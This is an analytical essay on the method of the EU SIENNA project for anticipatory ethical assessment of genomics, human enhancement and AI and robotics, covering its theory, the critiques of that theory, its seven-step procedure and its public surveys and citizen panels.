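# The SIENNA project's method: anticipatory technology ethics with stakeholder and public consultation

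## What SIENNA was and the theory it started from

SIENNA, whose full name begins *Stakeholder-informed ethics for new technologies*, was a European research project that ran from 1 October 2017 to 31 March 2021. It dealt with technologies that have a large impact on society, the economy and human rights, and it covered three fields: human genomics, the study of the human genome and the techniques for reading and altering it; human enhancement, the use of technology to raise people's abilities above their ordinary level; and artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics. The European Commission funded it through Horizon 2020, its research programme at the time. The budget was 4.0 million euros, according to CORDIS's final report to the Commission, which has the project's full name as its title.

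Philip Brey, a philosopher of technology at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, coordinated the project, with the British firm Trilateral Research as deputy. *The consortium's methodological handbook* (Rodrigues, Broadhead and colleagues, 2018) lists eleven core partners, each from a different country and three of them from outside Europe (Brazil, China and South Africa). Chuo University in Japan and the Berkman Klein Center in the United States were associate partners.

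The partners promised an ethical framework for each field and four practical products derived from it: guidelines for research ethics committees (the bodies that vet research proposals), codes of conduct for researchers, proposals for revising existing ethical frameworks, and proposals for changing the law. They also meant to generalise their methods so others could apply them to other technologies.

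"Relevant stakeholders" were to approve all of this. SIENNA defined a stakeholder broadly, as a person, group or organisation that may be affected by the project, could use its results, has a stated interest in its fields, or has relevant expertise. Both a patient group and a professor of robotics qualify. Under this definition, a project can truthfully report that it consulted stakeholders even if it mostly consulted experts.

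### Early control, late knowledge

The theory behind SIENNA starts from a dilemma about timing that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is still in the laboratory, people can change its course fairly cheaply, but nobody knows yet what products it will lead to or what they will do. By the time the effects are clear, companies have invested, users have formed habits, and changing course is slow and expensive. Brey, King and colleagues cite the book in SIENNA's final account of its method, *Generalised methodology for ethical assessment of emerging technologies* (2021), where they argue for ethical analysis as early as possible.

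SIENNA defined an ethical issue as any situation in which moral harm might occur, meaning that a moral value, virtue, norm or principle could be harmed. A street camera that could invade privacy raises an ethical issue even if it never does so and even if it also makes the street safer. If it does make the street safer, there is also a moral dilemma, because protecting privacy may mean less security. Foresight covers methods of exploring possible future developments, such as consulting experts, drawing up roadmaps and writing scenarios.

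Brey had worked on the timing problem well before SIENNA. In *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, Brey (2012) distinguished two ways to handle it. An ethicist can keep to generic issues, which will arise however the technology develops. For example, it was clear early on that nuclear power would produce radioactive waste, whatever the reactor design. This approach is reliable but catches few issues, since much of what people come to worry about depends on particular products and uses. Alternatively, the ethicist can forecast those products and uses and examine the issues they would raise. This catches many more issues, but some of the forecasts will be wrong. Brey chose forecasting and built his method, anticipatory technology ethics (ATE), on it.

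### Anticipatory technology ethics

ATE divides the analysis into three levels. *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT* (Brey, 2012) illustrates them with Ambient Intelligence, electronic surroundings that sense the people in them and respond to their behaviour and presumed wishes. Both 2012 papers use the term "artifact level" for what SIENNA later called the product level.

| Level | What the analyst examines | Kinds of ethical issue | Example from Ambient Intelligence |
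|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | The field as a whole, its subfields and its techniques | Features controversial in themselves; consequences of nearly every use; risks of where the technology may lead | The systems sense people and stay out of sight, so people may not know that data collection is going on |
| Product | Types of artefact and procedure that come out of the field | The same three kinds, now tied to a type of product | A device that recognises emotions raises privacy issues through that very ability |
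| Application | A product in use for a certain purpose, by certain users, in a certain setting | The purpose itself; side effects on users; effects on other people | A device asks its user for consent, but the user is a young child who cannot give it |

The division keeps analysts from stopping at the most general questions. Debate about genetic engineering and the dignity of life belongs at the technology level, but Brey warns against assuming that the most general issues are the most important. He thinks any fundamental objection to nuclear technology itself probably matters less than the specific issues with nuclear weapons and nuclear energy.

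Each level needs its own kind of knowledge. Brey considers engineers sufficient for the technology level, since they know the techniques and where these are heading. Products and applications require futures studies, the research field that examines possible and probable futures. The ethicist begins with existing forecasts, then surveys experts or gathers them at a round table. These experts may be engineers, professional forecasters, historians and sociologists of technology, or marketing specialists. The ethicist needs to do original forecasting only if these sources yield too little. Science fiction may supply ideas, provided someone then checks that they are feasible. Ethicists may also want to make their own forecasts on points that general studies skip, such as how people could abuse brain implants meant for psychiatric treatment.

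The ideal result would be a "systematic timed prediction" of products and applications across many areas of life. Brey acknowledges that no real study will achieve this. Forecasters will miss some products and predict others that never appear.

With the descriptions in hand, the analyst looks for clashes with moral values. A value like privacy is too abstract to hold up against a machine, so the analyst first translates it into conditions that either obtain in the world or do not. Suppose information privacy is the right to control access to information about oneself. The question is then whether people who live with a given system would have that control. The values themselves come from a checklist with four headings:

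- Harms and risks, which include bodily and psychological harm and damage to human capabilities, to the environment and to society.
- Rights, among them freedom, autonomy, dignity, privacy and property, with informed consent listed under autonomy and animal rights also included.
- Justice in distribution, both within a society and between rich and poor regions or between generations.
- Well-being and the common good, which run from health and friendship to democratic institutions and cultural diversity.

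Brey considers the checklist insufficient on its own, because most checklists would miss issues such as the proposal that advanced robots should have rights. He therefore tells the analyst to survey the ethics literature as well, and to examine products and applications from the bottom up, starting from the moral intuitions or values of particular people.

After identifying the issues, the analyst evaluates them by asking how serious each one is, how likely it is to become significant in society, and which other values it conflicts with. In the Ambient Intelligence case, the identification stage establishes that profiling people's behaviour threatens privacy. In the evaluation stage, the analyst considers the arguments for and against permitting it anyway, and the conflict between privacy and values such as security. Brey spends about a paragraph on evaluation and gives no procedure for answering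 its questions, so two analysts who weigh privacy against security differently would find little in either paper to help them settle the matter. In optional later stages, the analyst gives feedback to designers, assigns responsibilities or advises policymakers.

### What Brey found wanting in earlier methods

ATE grew out of a critique of three methods that also combined ethics with some view of the future. In ethical technology assessment, which Palm and Hansson proposed in 2006, the ethicist stays in close contact with developers and checks their work against a list of nine common issues. Brey kept the contact with developers in ATE, but he found the earlier method vague about what the ethicist should learn from them and how the ethical analysis should then proceed. The list also left out autonomy, human dignity, informed consent and distributive justice.

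Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding (2010) look further ahead by writing scenarios in which technology and morality change each other. For example, people may come to care less about privacy in a society where personal data is everywhere. One of their scenarios follows medical experiments on human beings in the Netherlands from 2010 to 2030. The scenario writer describes current moral beliefs, uses arguments from past disputes over technology to work out likely controversies, and judges which resolution is most plausible. Brey objects that this method predicts what people will argue about, whereas an ethicist should ask what they ought to be concerned about. A serious problem may go unnoticed in a complicated system and never cause a public controversy, and a controversy may rest on a misunderstanding of the technology.

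The ETICA project studied emerging information technologies, and its method came closest to what Brey wanted. He adopted its distinction between identifying and evaluating issues but doubted the project's claim to be doing futures research. Its main sources were government papers, academic articles and published company visions, few of which used any forecasting method, and the ETICA researchers mostly pooled these predictions without testing them. Their analysis of robotics was also largely generic and considered only a few types of robot in detail.

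The criticisms are reasonable, but ATE's checklist contains values that are widely accepted now, and neither 2012 paper includes a step for asking whether people will rank them the same way in twenty years. Boenink and her co-authors had built their method around that question.

### Why SIENNA did not use ATE alone

In 2018 the SIENNA partners reviewed seven methods before choosing their own. Brey, who had developed anticipatory technology ethics (ATE), led the work on that part of the handbook. Rodrigues and colleagues praise ATE's three levels as a structured and comprehensive way to analyse a technology, but note that it is unclear how to conduct ethical evaluations with ATE and that it does not include consultation. They recommended drawing on both ATE and the ethical impact assessment from SATORI, an earlier EU project.

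David Wright proposed ethical impact assessment around 2010 for developers of information technology. He took four principles from medical ethics (autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, justice) and added privacy and data protection. He attached questions for developers to work through with stakeholders, such as whether people without computer skills will get training. Brey admired the procedures for involving stakeholders, but complained that Wright never explained where knowledge of future products would come from. He thought the method suited a concrete design project better than a whole emerging field.

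SATORI brought the two men's approaches together. Its six stages are a threshold analysis, preparation, identification of ethical impacts, evaluation of them, remedial action, and review and audit. Assessors consult stakeholders at several of these stages, so SATORI could supply the consultation that ATE lacked. It is more doubtful that SATORI could supply a way of evaluating, because by the partners' own assessment it was weak in much the same area as ATE. Rodrigues and colleagues fault it for giving no detailed instructions on how to use its various methods of ethical analysis.

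Three years later, Brey and colleagues listed the engagement of stakeholders and experts, at different phases of the analysis, as one of ATE's four key characteristics. This contradicts the 2018 statement that ATE has no consultation, and the original 2012 text fully supports neither description. The 2012 method relies on experts for its forecasts. Consulting stakeholders, in the everyday sense of the people whom a technology will affect, is optional, because a bottom-up analysis can draw either on values that stakeholders express or on the analyst's own intuitions.

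The earlier description is therefore closer to the truth about the public but wrong about experts, while the later one seems to attribute SIENNA's own practice to the theory. That would be an easy mistake to make, because SIENNA's definition of a stakeholder includes people with expertise. SIENNA added to ATE the surveys and citizen panels that gave the project much of its character.

### The charge of speculation

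Consultation does not address the more basic worry that the futures under discussion may never come. Nordmann (2007) raised this objection to the ethics of nanotechnology in *If and Then*, five years before Brey published ATE. He describes arguments that start with an "if" about some barely conceivable technology and end with a "then" that supposedly needs attention now, although the "if" has been forgotten. For example, we can legitimately say that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder, but it is a sleight of hand to conclude that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder.

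Nordmann has three complaints about such arguments. They rest on credulity, so they do not deserve the respect due to serious foresight. They waste scarce ethical concern on incredible futures while present developments go unexamined. He also argues that the questions they raise are unintelligible for systematic reasons.

Nordmann's main target was human enhancement, one of SIENNA's three fields. He objects to ethical debate about unlimited lifespans or machines that join minds together, which would need scientific breakthroughs that nobody can count on. He does not object to debate about effects that people can already get from, say, spectacles or cosmetic surgery. Examples of enhancement products can blur this distinction. Rodrigues and colleagues list nootropic drugs (drugs meant to improve thinking), which people were already taking in 2018, together with life-extension gene therapy,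 which was still only a hope.

In 2015, Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, proposed a different response to uncertainty, which was to treat the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment. He argued that foresight cannot reveal the most important consequences because technology and society shape each other as they develop. He would therefore ask whether it is acceptable to experiment with a technology in society before asking whether the technology itself is acceptable. According to Brey's (2017) summary in *Ethics of Emerging Technology*, the proposal sets thirteen conditions, derived from respect for people, beneficence and justice. For instance, those running the experiment must contain hazards as far as is reasonable, inform the people involved, and obtain approval from democratically legitimate bodies. They should also introduce the technology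 in small steps, so that everyone can learn from each one.

SIENNA's first answer to van de Poel was weak. Rodrigues and colleagues allowed that his approach might suit projects that can avoid speculation, but set it aside because emerging fields require some speculation. Van de Poel distrusts speculation precisely because emerging fields are hard to predict, so this answer restates the disagreement without resolving it. They had also limited their review to methods that use foresight or stakeholder engagement, which already favoured anticipatory approaches.

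Brey argues the case better in his 2017 chapter, where he points out that some consequences are fairly easy to know. If several firms are developing household robots that store personal information, one can confidently predict new privacy risks. It is harder to know whether conscious robots of superhuman intelligence will exist within thirty years. Foresight is more reliable over one to five years than over thirty, and most reliable when there is information about products already in development. This partly answers Nordmann, who also wants attention paid to the present conditions that determine whether the "if" can come true.

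Forecasts of the near future can also be wrong. Brey and colleagues themselves describe how researchers in the 2010s wrongly expected self-driving cars to be in wide use within five to ten years. They blame forecasters for looking only at the cars and ignoring roads, regulation and cyclists, and suggest that urban planners and legal scholars would probably have given longer estimates. They may be right, but they made this judgment in hindsight, and it doesn't help future forecasters identify which experts they have left out.

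Brey's other reply is that modern foresight maps possible or plausible futures and is no longer meant to predict. This can be useful even if none of those futures arrives. For example, we can see that advanced 3D printers create a risk of illegal weapons without forecasting how many people will print guns at home. Foresight can also show what else would have to change if electric vehicles replaced petrol ones. Brey and colleagues take the same position. It is a substantial retreat from the "timed prediction" of 2012, and it answers Nordmann's first complaint as long as the analyst keeps treating hypothetical futures as hypothetical.

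It makes Nordmann's second complaint harder to answer, because there are far more possible futures than predicted ones and ethicists have no more time than before. Brey and colleagues concede that the number of issues may overwhelm a small project, and advise weighing the probability of each issue against its ethical importance. By their reckoning, an unlikely issue that would affect all of humanity counts for more than a near-certain one that would affect a single person. The arithmetic is sensible, but it needs at least rough probabilities, which are hard to get from foresight. It also allows a very improbable issue to take priority if its consequences would be large enough. Brey's replies concern the reliability of foresight and do not address Nordmann's third complaint.

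Anticipatory ethics has a stronger argument against van de Poel than the one SIENNA first used. A social experiment begins when a technology enters society, and by then developers have already made many of the choices that Collingridge worried about. Van de Poel's conditions offer little guidance on which line of research to pursue in the first place. Brey and colleagues make a related criticism, that experimental approaches set general terms for managing a technology but do not directly address the ethical issues it raises. Yet taking small, reversible steps keeps a technology open to correction, so van de Poel also has an answer to part of Collingridge's dilemma. SIENNA's final report, which had van de Poel as one of its three reviewers, also makes a concession to him by acknowledging that the project's foresight methods take a rather linear view of innovation and need to draw more on research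 into how technology and society interact.

Brey had already conceded in 2017 that nobody had thoroughly tested current foresight methods, and that it might be best to combine the two approaches, using experiments where good foresight is impossible. That seems the right conclusion from the exchange. The replies justify using foresight to list things to watch for, especially with products already in development, but they don't justify much confidence in the entries about the distant future.

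Grunwald, another participant in the nanotechnology debate, accepts speculation about future technologies as long as one makes clear what kind of knowledge it offers. He argues that it is never applied ethics and prefers to call it explorative philosophy. On his view, SIENNA was free to explore life-extension gene therapy but would have needed more reliable knowledge before writing a code of conduct for it.

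## How experts analysed the three technologies

SIENNA's researchers started with a six-step procedure, which Rodrigues and colleagues set out in 2018. Analysts settled the subject, described the technology, identified its impacts and stakeholders, identified the ethical issues, analysed and evaluated those issues, and could then make recommendations. After trying the procedure on all three fields, the researchers completed a revised version with seven steps in February 2021.

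Brey and colleagues added a separate step for dividing a field into the levels of technology, product and application. This had been part of describing the field, but the researchers had found it easy to underestimate how hard it was. They also separated evaluation from analysis and joined it to the recommendations at the end. An ethicist can now finish step 6 by explaining how face recognition in street cameras sets privacy against security, without saying which should take priority. SIENNA calls this comprehension-oriented analysis. Solution-oriented analysis also includes a judgment, for example that security staff may use such cameras, but only with a database of wanted criminals.

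The second change formalised a division the partners had already intended. In 2018 they planned to leave moral judgments on the main value conflicts out of the ethical analysis reports and make them in later reports.

| Step | Who does it | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set subject, aim and scope | The coordinator, with the people who will use the results | A statement of what to study, how far ahead to look and whom the analysts answer to |
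| 2. Divide the subject into levels | Philosophers of technology, or social researchers who study science and technology | An outline of the field, its products and their uses |
| 3. Describe the subject | Researchers who can explain technical matters plainly; technical experts check the drafts | A description of the present and possible future technology at each level |
| 4. Identify impacts and stakeholders | Specialists in impact assessment, such as sociologists, economists and ecologists | A list of likely and possible effects, and of the people affected |
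| 5. Identify ethical issues | Ethicists, with help from technologists, futurists and members of the public | A list of the values and principles at risk at each level |
| 6. Analyse the issues | Ethicists | An account of how the issues conflict or depend on each other, with arguments on each side |
| 7. Evaluate and recommend (optional) | Ethicists, with people who make and apply policy | Moral judgments and proposals for action |

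### Dividing and describing a field

In step 1 the analysts may choose to study a whole field, one type of product, one area of use such as healthcare, one group of users or one kind of impact. They also decide how many steps to carry out. A company that wants a quick overview can stop after step 5.

Step 2 requires judgement because some methods fit more than one level. Geneticists use CRISPR, a method for editing genes, to develop other things, which makes it a basic technique, but people outside the field can use it as a ready-made process, which makes it a product. Brey and colleagues propose placing methods that are heavy in theory and that specialists adapt to their needs at the technology level, and standardised methods that non-specialists can use at the product level. A method may move from one level to the other over time. In AI, they classify convolutional neural networks (a design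 often used to recognise images) as a technique, and they classify the software libraries that programmers use to set up these networks as products.

The report first assigns these divisions to philosophers, with technologists only checking them for accuracy, because relying closely on technologists might distort the result. Later, however, it assigns the task to experts in ethics and in the technology, preferably in a focus group or at a round table. The two arrangements could easily produce different divisions, and all the later steps build on them.

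In step 4, impact includes both measurable effects and what a technology symbolises, as with a sex robot that looks like a child. The analysts also list affected people whom nobody will be able to consult, so that the ethicists still consider their interests.

### Looking twenty years ahead

SIENNA chose a horizon of twenty years. Jansen, Broadhead and colleagues (2018) explain in *State-of-the-art Review* that a longer horizon would have made their study of AI and robotics too speculative, while a shorter one would have made it less useful for anticipation. This compromise was not based on evidence about how far ahead foresight can reach. Brey and colleagues recommend only five to seven years for scenarios in impact assessment, so that predictions can rest on existing knowledge, and most of SIENNA's twenty years fall beyond that range.

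In 2018 the partners considered literature searches, interviews, focus groups, scenarios and the Delphi method. In a Delphi study, experts answer several rounds of questionnaires anonymously and may revise their answers after seeing the others'. Rodrigues and colleagues warn that this formal routine can make subjective judgments look like scientific results. They also report that Iden, Methlie and Christensen found, in a 2017 review of the literature, that no single foresight method seems to have a robust and coherent foundation.

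The 2021 version recommends a different set of tools:

- Environmental scanning, in which experts repeatedly check the material coming in and adjust the search.
- Relevance trees, which sort that material into levels and groups. The earlier ETICA project used one to reduce more than 140 descriptions of technologies to eleven.
- Roadmaps, which chart the steps from the present to a future state. Analysts can attach probabilities to the links between steps.
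- Multiple perspectives, in which a panel considers the technology itself, the organisations that will use it and the individuals who drive it. Edison built an electricity grid in order to sell light bulbs, and nobody could have foreseen that by studying the bulb alone.
- Future visions, which are short accounts of a world where every ethical problem on the list has come true.

The first three mainly organise what people already believe about the future. A roadmap, for example, can show a probability only if someone supplies it. SIENNA's own experience also provides little evidence for the new set, because Brey and colleagues mention expert consultation in their description of the AI study's foresight, but not trees or roadmaps.

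Future visions are the most doubtful of the five. Brey and colleagues call them essentially works of fiction, suggest that a project might hire a professional writer, and recommend them for convincing funders and other outsiders that the work matters. In such a story everything goes wrong together, although Brey and colleagues also tell analysts to weigh how probable each issue is. A reader could easily forget that the story is only an "if", which was Nordmann's complaint.

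### Finding and analysing the issues

The researchers drew ethical issues mainly from the existing ethics literature. Where there was little of it, they did their own analysis, relying mostly on their moral intuitions and the standard methods of applied ethics. They asked outside ethicists to identify any issues the team had missed and worked through Brey's checklist. They also used bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, to find debates in particular countries and languages that might not have reached the international discussion.

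This combination should identify most of the problems ethicists were already worried about. It is weaker at finding new ones, and Brey and colleagues say no process can guarantee finding them. To look for new problems, they suggest scenarios and other speculative methods, and loosely structured meetings with technologists, futurists and the public.

Two of Brey and colleagues' practical suggestions could introduce bias at this stage. The first is to use how often each issue occurs in the project's database as a guide to its importance. Frequency measures how much people have written about an issue, which may have little to do with how much harm it could cause. The second is to make researchers choose their terms from a central list. This prevents confusion, but the choice of a word can partly settle a moral question before the analysis begins. In Brey and colleagues' own example, a capitalist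 would call a commercial service "monetisation" and a Marxist would call it "exploitation".

The three levels are especially useful in step 6. An analyst who considered only the technology level would miss exceptions to the general trade-off people often describe between privacy and security in surveillance. A particular product may protect a place with little threat to anyone's privacy, while staff monitored by their employer may lose privacy with no gain in security.

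### Self-driving cars, step by step

Brey and colleagues take the operating software of autonomous cars through all seven steps. Rodrigues and colleagues had taken it through the earlier six.

In step 1 of the 2021 version, the analysts aim to find ethical issues in the software's decisions, and they limit the scope to road safety. Because they study a single product, they skip the technology and application levels in step 2. They sort the software by the six levels of automation that the engineering association SAE defines, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). In step 3 they describe these levels. At levels 1 and 2 the driver must watch the road. At level 3 the system does all the driving but may prompt the driver to take over, and at level 4 it can pull over safely if the driver does not respond. At level 5 it can drive in any conditions that a human driver could.

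In step 4 the analysts identify drivers, other road users, designers and sellers as stakeholders. The possible impacts include greater safety, new dangers, economic growth and the loss of professional drivers' jobs. The ethical issues in step 5 are unreliable software, decisions made just before a crash, responsibility for accidents, surveillance, unemployment, the loss of driving skills, hacking, and the power of large companies. Several of these have little to do with road safety, so the analysts have already gone beyond the scope they set.

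In step 6, the analysts identify a conflict over crashes: passengers want their own car to put them first, while people in general prefer cars that minimise harm to everyone on the road. The analysts also say that responsibility most likely falls on the owner and the designers or manufacturers. Although this step is supposed to stop short of moral judgment, they make one when they say that safeguards against data misuse and corporate abuses, together with compensation for drivers who lose their jobs, "would go a long way" towards justifying fully autonomous cars.

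The three possible conclusions in step 7 are that mass introduction is permissible with those safeguards, that the software should be strictly utilitarian (it should minimise total harm), and that the designers bear the moral or at least the legal responsibility.

None of these follows from the earlier steps. The finding that passengers and the general public want different things does not settle whose wishes a carmaker should follow. Someone who believes that a company owes special protection to its own customers could accept every fact in the analysis and still reject utilitarian software. The 2018 version suggests that responsibility ultimately rests with the owner. The two versions give different answers to the same case, despite using nearly the same procedure, and neither contains an argument for its answer. To choose between them, an analyst would need to decide whether responsibility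 should lie with whoever controls the software or whoever decides to put the car on the road. The conditions for mass introduction also include no safety standard, even though safety was the subject.

These are short illustrations with tentative conclusions, not finished evaluations. Brey and colleagues say that a real evaluation must argue thoroughly that its conclusion is better than the alternatives. They suggest drawing premises from a moral framework adopted in step 1, which in SIENNA meant human rights and broadly European values, or from the considered opinion of the people affected. Human rights would help little here, since passengers and pedestrians have the same right to life.

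### The study of AI and robotics

SIENNA applied the method most fully to AI and robotics, in two reports. The first, by Jansen and colleagues, covers roughly the first four steps. It describes 24 subfields, from machine learning to nanorobotics, along with 21 areas of application, and assesses several dozen impacts. The literature and the experts the team interviewed pointed to autonomous weapons as the most harmful application and medical diagnosis as the most beneficial.

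The second report, from 2019, contains the ethical analysis. The researchers identified about 35 general issues, concerning aims such as superintelligence, techniques such as machine learning, and risks such as mass unemployment. They then examined 17 types of product, including computer vision systems and humanoid robots, as well as 23 application domains and six ways of grouping users. The coverage is impressive, but the report's 226 pages leave little room for depth, with an average of fewer than three pages for each of these roughly 80 headings.

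The researchers stopped after step 6. They had planned to evaluate the issues through general ethics guidelines, but dropped that plan after other organisations published their own guidelines. The most complete application of the method therefore did not test its evaluation step.

The researchers also did not follow the numbered steps strictly. They defined the aim of the ethical analysis, which belongs to step 1, only in the second report. By then, Jansen and colleagues had already reached some moral conclusions in step 4, which was meant to be descriptive. They advised policymakers to give priority to job losses, and to avoid any application whose expected losses outweigh its probable benefits in the long run. Brey and colleagues accept that some implicit moral judgment is hard to avoid even in step 6.

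### Why the other fields fitted less well

The researchers say they were perhaps less thorough with human enhancement and human genomics, partly because the 2018 method suited these fields less.

Human enhancement technologies are grouped by their purpose. Pharmaceuticals, information technology and neurotechnology can all serve that purpose, but they share few techniques to examine at the technology level, so the ethical questions at that level are mostly about the purpose itself. Brey and colleagues give the example of a tension between an enhancement's possible benefit to one person and the pressure it puts on others to do the same. At the lower levels, analysts can then identify where this pressure is greatest. It may be weaker for products that improve people's mood, because feeling better gives little competitive advantage.

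Genomics has many shared techniques but few uses outside medicine, so there was less to analyse at the application level. The researchers did find some important exceptions in law enforcement, surveillance and defence. These exceptions matter because greater knowledge of people's genomes raises the risk of discrimination, a general issue in genomics, and police can discriminate in ways that hospitals cannot.

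The final version explicitly allows analysts to define a field by its purpose, function or area of use. That should help with enhancement, but SIENNA ended a month after completing this version, and Brey and colleagues list further case studies using it as future work.

### How the AI expectations look in 2026

Eight of the twenty years have passed, enough to partly check what Jansen and colleagues expected of AI in 2018. They expected computers to create, or help create, media and entertainment, and conversational systems to work in customer service, and both are now common. They also correctly noted that deep learning was spreading from computer vision into speech and language.

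These successes are easy to overrate. Virtual assistants were already on people's phones in 2018, so their use in customer service was easy to foresee. The expectations in the summary also give no quantities and no dates within the twenty years, and the one about entertainment would have been just as correct if only a few studios had experimented with AI. The ethics depend heavily on the scale and manner of use. An ethicist who knew only that computers would co-create entertainment could not have told whether this would affect a few experimental studios or the livelihoods of most illustrators and musicians.

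Other statements are too vague to check. Jansen and colleagues listed a potential rise in unemployment in both low-skilled and professional work, but a "potential" rise is compatible with almost any result.

An expectation is not wrong just because it has not come true yet. The 2018 list includes pilotless passenger jets and robots that arrest people, and the deadline for both is 2038.

In 2018, Jansen and colleagues divided AI research into "strong AI", which aims at any mental task a human can perform, and "weak AI", which handles specific domains. They described weak AI as dominant at the time. Today's leading models fit poorly into that category, since the same model can write software, interpret images and answer questions in many academic subjects. This makes step 2 harder in practice, because a single model can now belong to several of the product types that the 2019 study examined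 separately.

### Limits the authors admit

Brey and colleagues acknowledge that they only partly integrated foresight and impact assessment with ethical analysis, and they propose new ways of combining ethics with scenarios or Delphi studies. They also concede that their view of innovation is linear. Such a view risks technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society only receives the effects. The order of the steps encourages this belief, because researchers describe the future technology in step 3 and work out its effects on society in step 4, although society's reactions will change the technology and how people use it. For example, a law that made carmakers liable for every crash would affect which self-driving systems they chose to build.

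The multiple perspectives exercise is meant to counter this, but it needs a panel of at least about six people with different backgrounds. The method allows smaller teams to return to step 3 once they have thought about how lawmakers, companies and users might respond. Brey and colleagues recommend revisiting the description after step 5, but mainly to add technologies that turn out to matter ethically.

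## How stakeholders and the public were consulted

Before they wrote their recommendations, SIENNA's partners interviewed experts and stakeholders, held workshops, ran telephone surveys in eleven countries and convened panels of citizens in five (Hamlyn, Brey and colleagues, 2019, *Public views on artificial intelligence and robots*). They also invited public comments on draft reports. These methods reached different people, so findings from one can rarely substitute for findings from another.

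### Experts and organisations

The workshops were for scientists, ethicists, research ethics committees, professional bodies, civil society groups, companies and policymakers. Jansen and colleagues were already interviewing experts in 2018, before the public was consulted.

Stakeholders can correct a mistaken account of a technique or warn that no ethics committee will have time to read the guidance, but their views are a poor guide to what everyone else thinks. A company has products to sell, and a patient group may speak for its members without ever having asked them about gene editing. Comments on drafts are useful because they concern actual proposals, but they come only from people who have heard of the consultation and are willing to read a long report.

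### The telephone surveys

The research company Kantar carried out the surveys and citizen panels, which together had a budget of about 1 million euros, a quarter of SIENNA's total.

In March and April 2019, Kantar's interviewers telephoned about 1,000 adults in each of eleven countries. Seven were in the EU (France, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden), and the others were Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United States. The partners had planned to survey China, where SIENNA had a member, but chose South Korea instead because a new Chinese law prohibited social surveys without the government's prior consent. The change had a small effect on the averages, in which each country counts equally. For example, South Koreans were unusually favourable to human-like robots, but excluding them would lower average support only from 29% to about 27%.

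Each call covered all three technologies and was meant to last fifteen minutes. The AI questions took a median of 4.2 minutes. Kantar had tested the questionnaire on ten people in each of the Netherlands, Poland and South Africa, found some of the planned questions too complex, and simplified them. *Public views on genetics, genomics and gene editing* (Hanson, Howard and colleagues, 2019) and *Public views of human enhancement technologies in 11 EU and non-EU countries* (Prudhomme, Nagel and colleagues, 2019) report the answers on the other two technologies.

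| Field | What people judged | Average of the 11 countries | Highest and lowest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and robotics | It would be okay for robots in workplaces and public places to look and behave like humans | 29% agreed, 52% disagreed | South Korea 52%, France 17% |
| AI and robotics | Within 20 years, intelligent machines will be able to replace professionals such as doctors and lawyers | 45% thought it likely, 53% unlikely | South Korea 72%, Germany 31% |
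| AI and robotics | What would happen to inequality if machines could do most human jobs | 61% expected more, 11% less | More: Spain 71%, South Africa 50% |
| Genomics | All babies should have all their genes or DNA analysed at birth | 43% agreed, 36% disagreed | South Africa 75%, Germany 22% |
| Genomics | Parents will feel pressured to test unborn babies if such testing becomes common | 79% thought it likely, 19% unlikely | Greece 88%, Brazil 66% |
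| Enhancement | Technology to make people more intelligent | 55% supported it, 43% opposed it | Brazil 75%, France 35% |
| Enhancement | Technology to make people live to 120 | 47% supported it, 50% opposed it | Brazil 67%, Germany 23% |
| Enhancement | Parents should be allowed to enhance certain features of a healthy baby | 36% agreed, 62% disagreed | South Africa 72%, Sweden 15% |

The figures for doctors and lawyers come from the body of the AI report. The executive summary reverses them, which makes the public appear slightly credulous rather than sceptical.

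Respondents' views depended heavily on a technology's purpose. Hanson and colleagues found that 65% would accept laboratory experiments on human embryos to learn how to treat serious health conditions, while 65% rejected the same kind of experiment if the aim was to increase human intelligence. More than half supported technology to make people more intelligent, but far fewer wanted parents to enhance a healthy baby. This fits SIENNA's division into levels, since people seem to approve of or reject particular uses, and a single question about "gene editing" or "enhancement" would have hidden that.

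Respondents were also more positive about intelligent machines in general than about particular effects. While 46% felt positive and 30% negative about the machines' impact on their country, 55% expected people to have less control over their own decisions if such machines were everywhere. Quoting only one of these results can make the public seem more hopeful or more fearful than the full results suggest.

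### What the survey answers are worth

The wording of some questions probably influenced the answers. Before the embryo questions, interviewers described an embryo as "an unborn baby at a very early stage of development", which many defenders of embryo research would dispute. They then asked about using embryos "for any purpose". This could mean "for some purpose or other", which people could accept, or "for every purpose", which they would have good reason to refuse, so the 60% who called it unacceptable may not share an opinion. Similarly, in the enhancement survey, an average of 56% supported technology to improve people's moral values, but the question named no values, so supporters may each have imagined other people coming to share their own.

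Hamlyn and colleagues also apply one of their results too broadly. Interviewers asked people to suppose that machines could do most of the jobs humans do now, and 61% expected more inequality. The report describes this as an expectation about "more widespread use" of machines in the workplace, which is a much milder change.

Several questions asked respondents for predictions rather than judgements about what is acceptable. For example, 79% said that parents will feel pressured to test unborn babies. This shows that the worry is common, but respondents have no special knowledge of what parents will do, and they did not say whether the pressure would be wrong. The figure supports little more than what Hanson and colleagues conclude, which is that there may be a need for an ethical framework that takes such concerns into account and for more research on the social effects of testing.

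The survey's response rate was 2% in Brazil, Germany and the United States, and no higher than 8% in any country. Kantar adjusted the results for age, gender, education and employment, but this cannot correct for any greater willingness to be interviewed among people who like technology. In South Korea, 76% of those interviewed had a university degree, compared with 36% of the population. Correcting this took such heavy weighting that the margin of error rose to 5.9 percentage points, about what a simple random sample of 275 people would give. South Korea's lead on human-like robots is far too large to be explained by sampling error, though it could still partly reflect who agreed to be interviewed.

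These findings date from 2019. Interviewers explained AI using Siri, self-driving car software and facial recognition programs as examples, and half the respondents said they had heard or read at least a fair amount about it. Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous, which roughly matches the enthusiasm in South Korea and Brazil seven years earlier.

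### The citizen panels

The panels were meant to give people a chance to explain their opinions, which a survey does not. According to SIENNA's *Qualitative research exploring public attitudes to AI and robotics* (2019), 253 people took part, between 50 and 53 in each of Paris, Hamburg, Warsaw, Athens and Madrid. Each panel met on one Saturday in April 2019. After a short introduction, the participants split into groups of ten or eleven and spent two hours on each technology, with a Kantar moderator and printed handouts. A few SIENNA researchers or their colleagues were there to answer questions.

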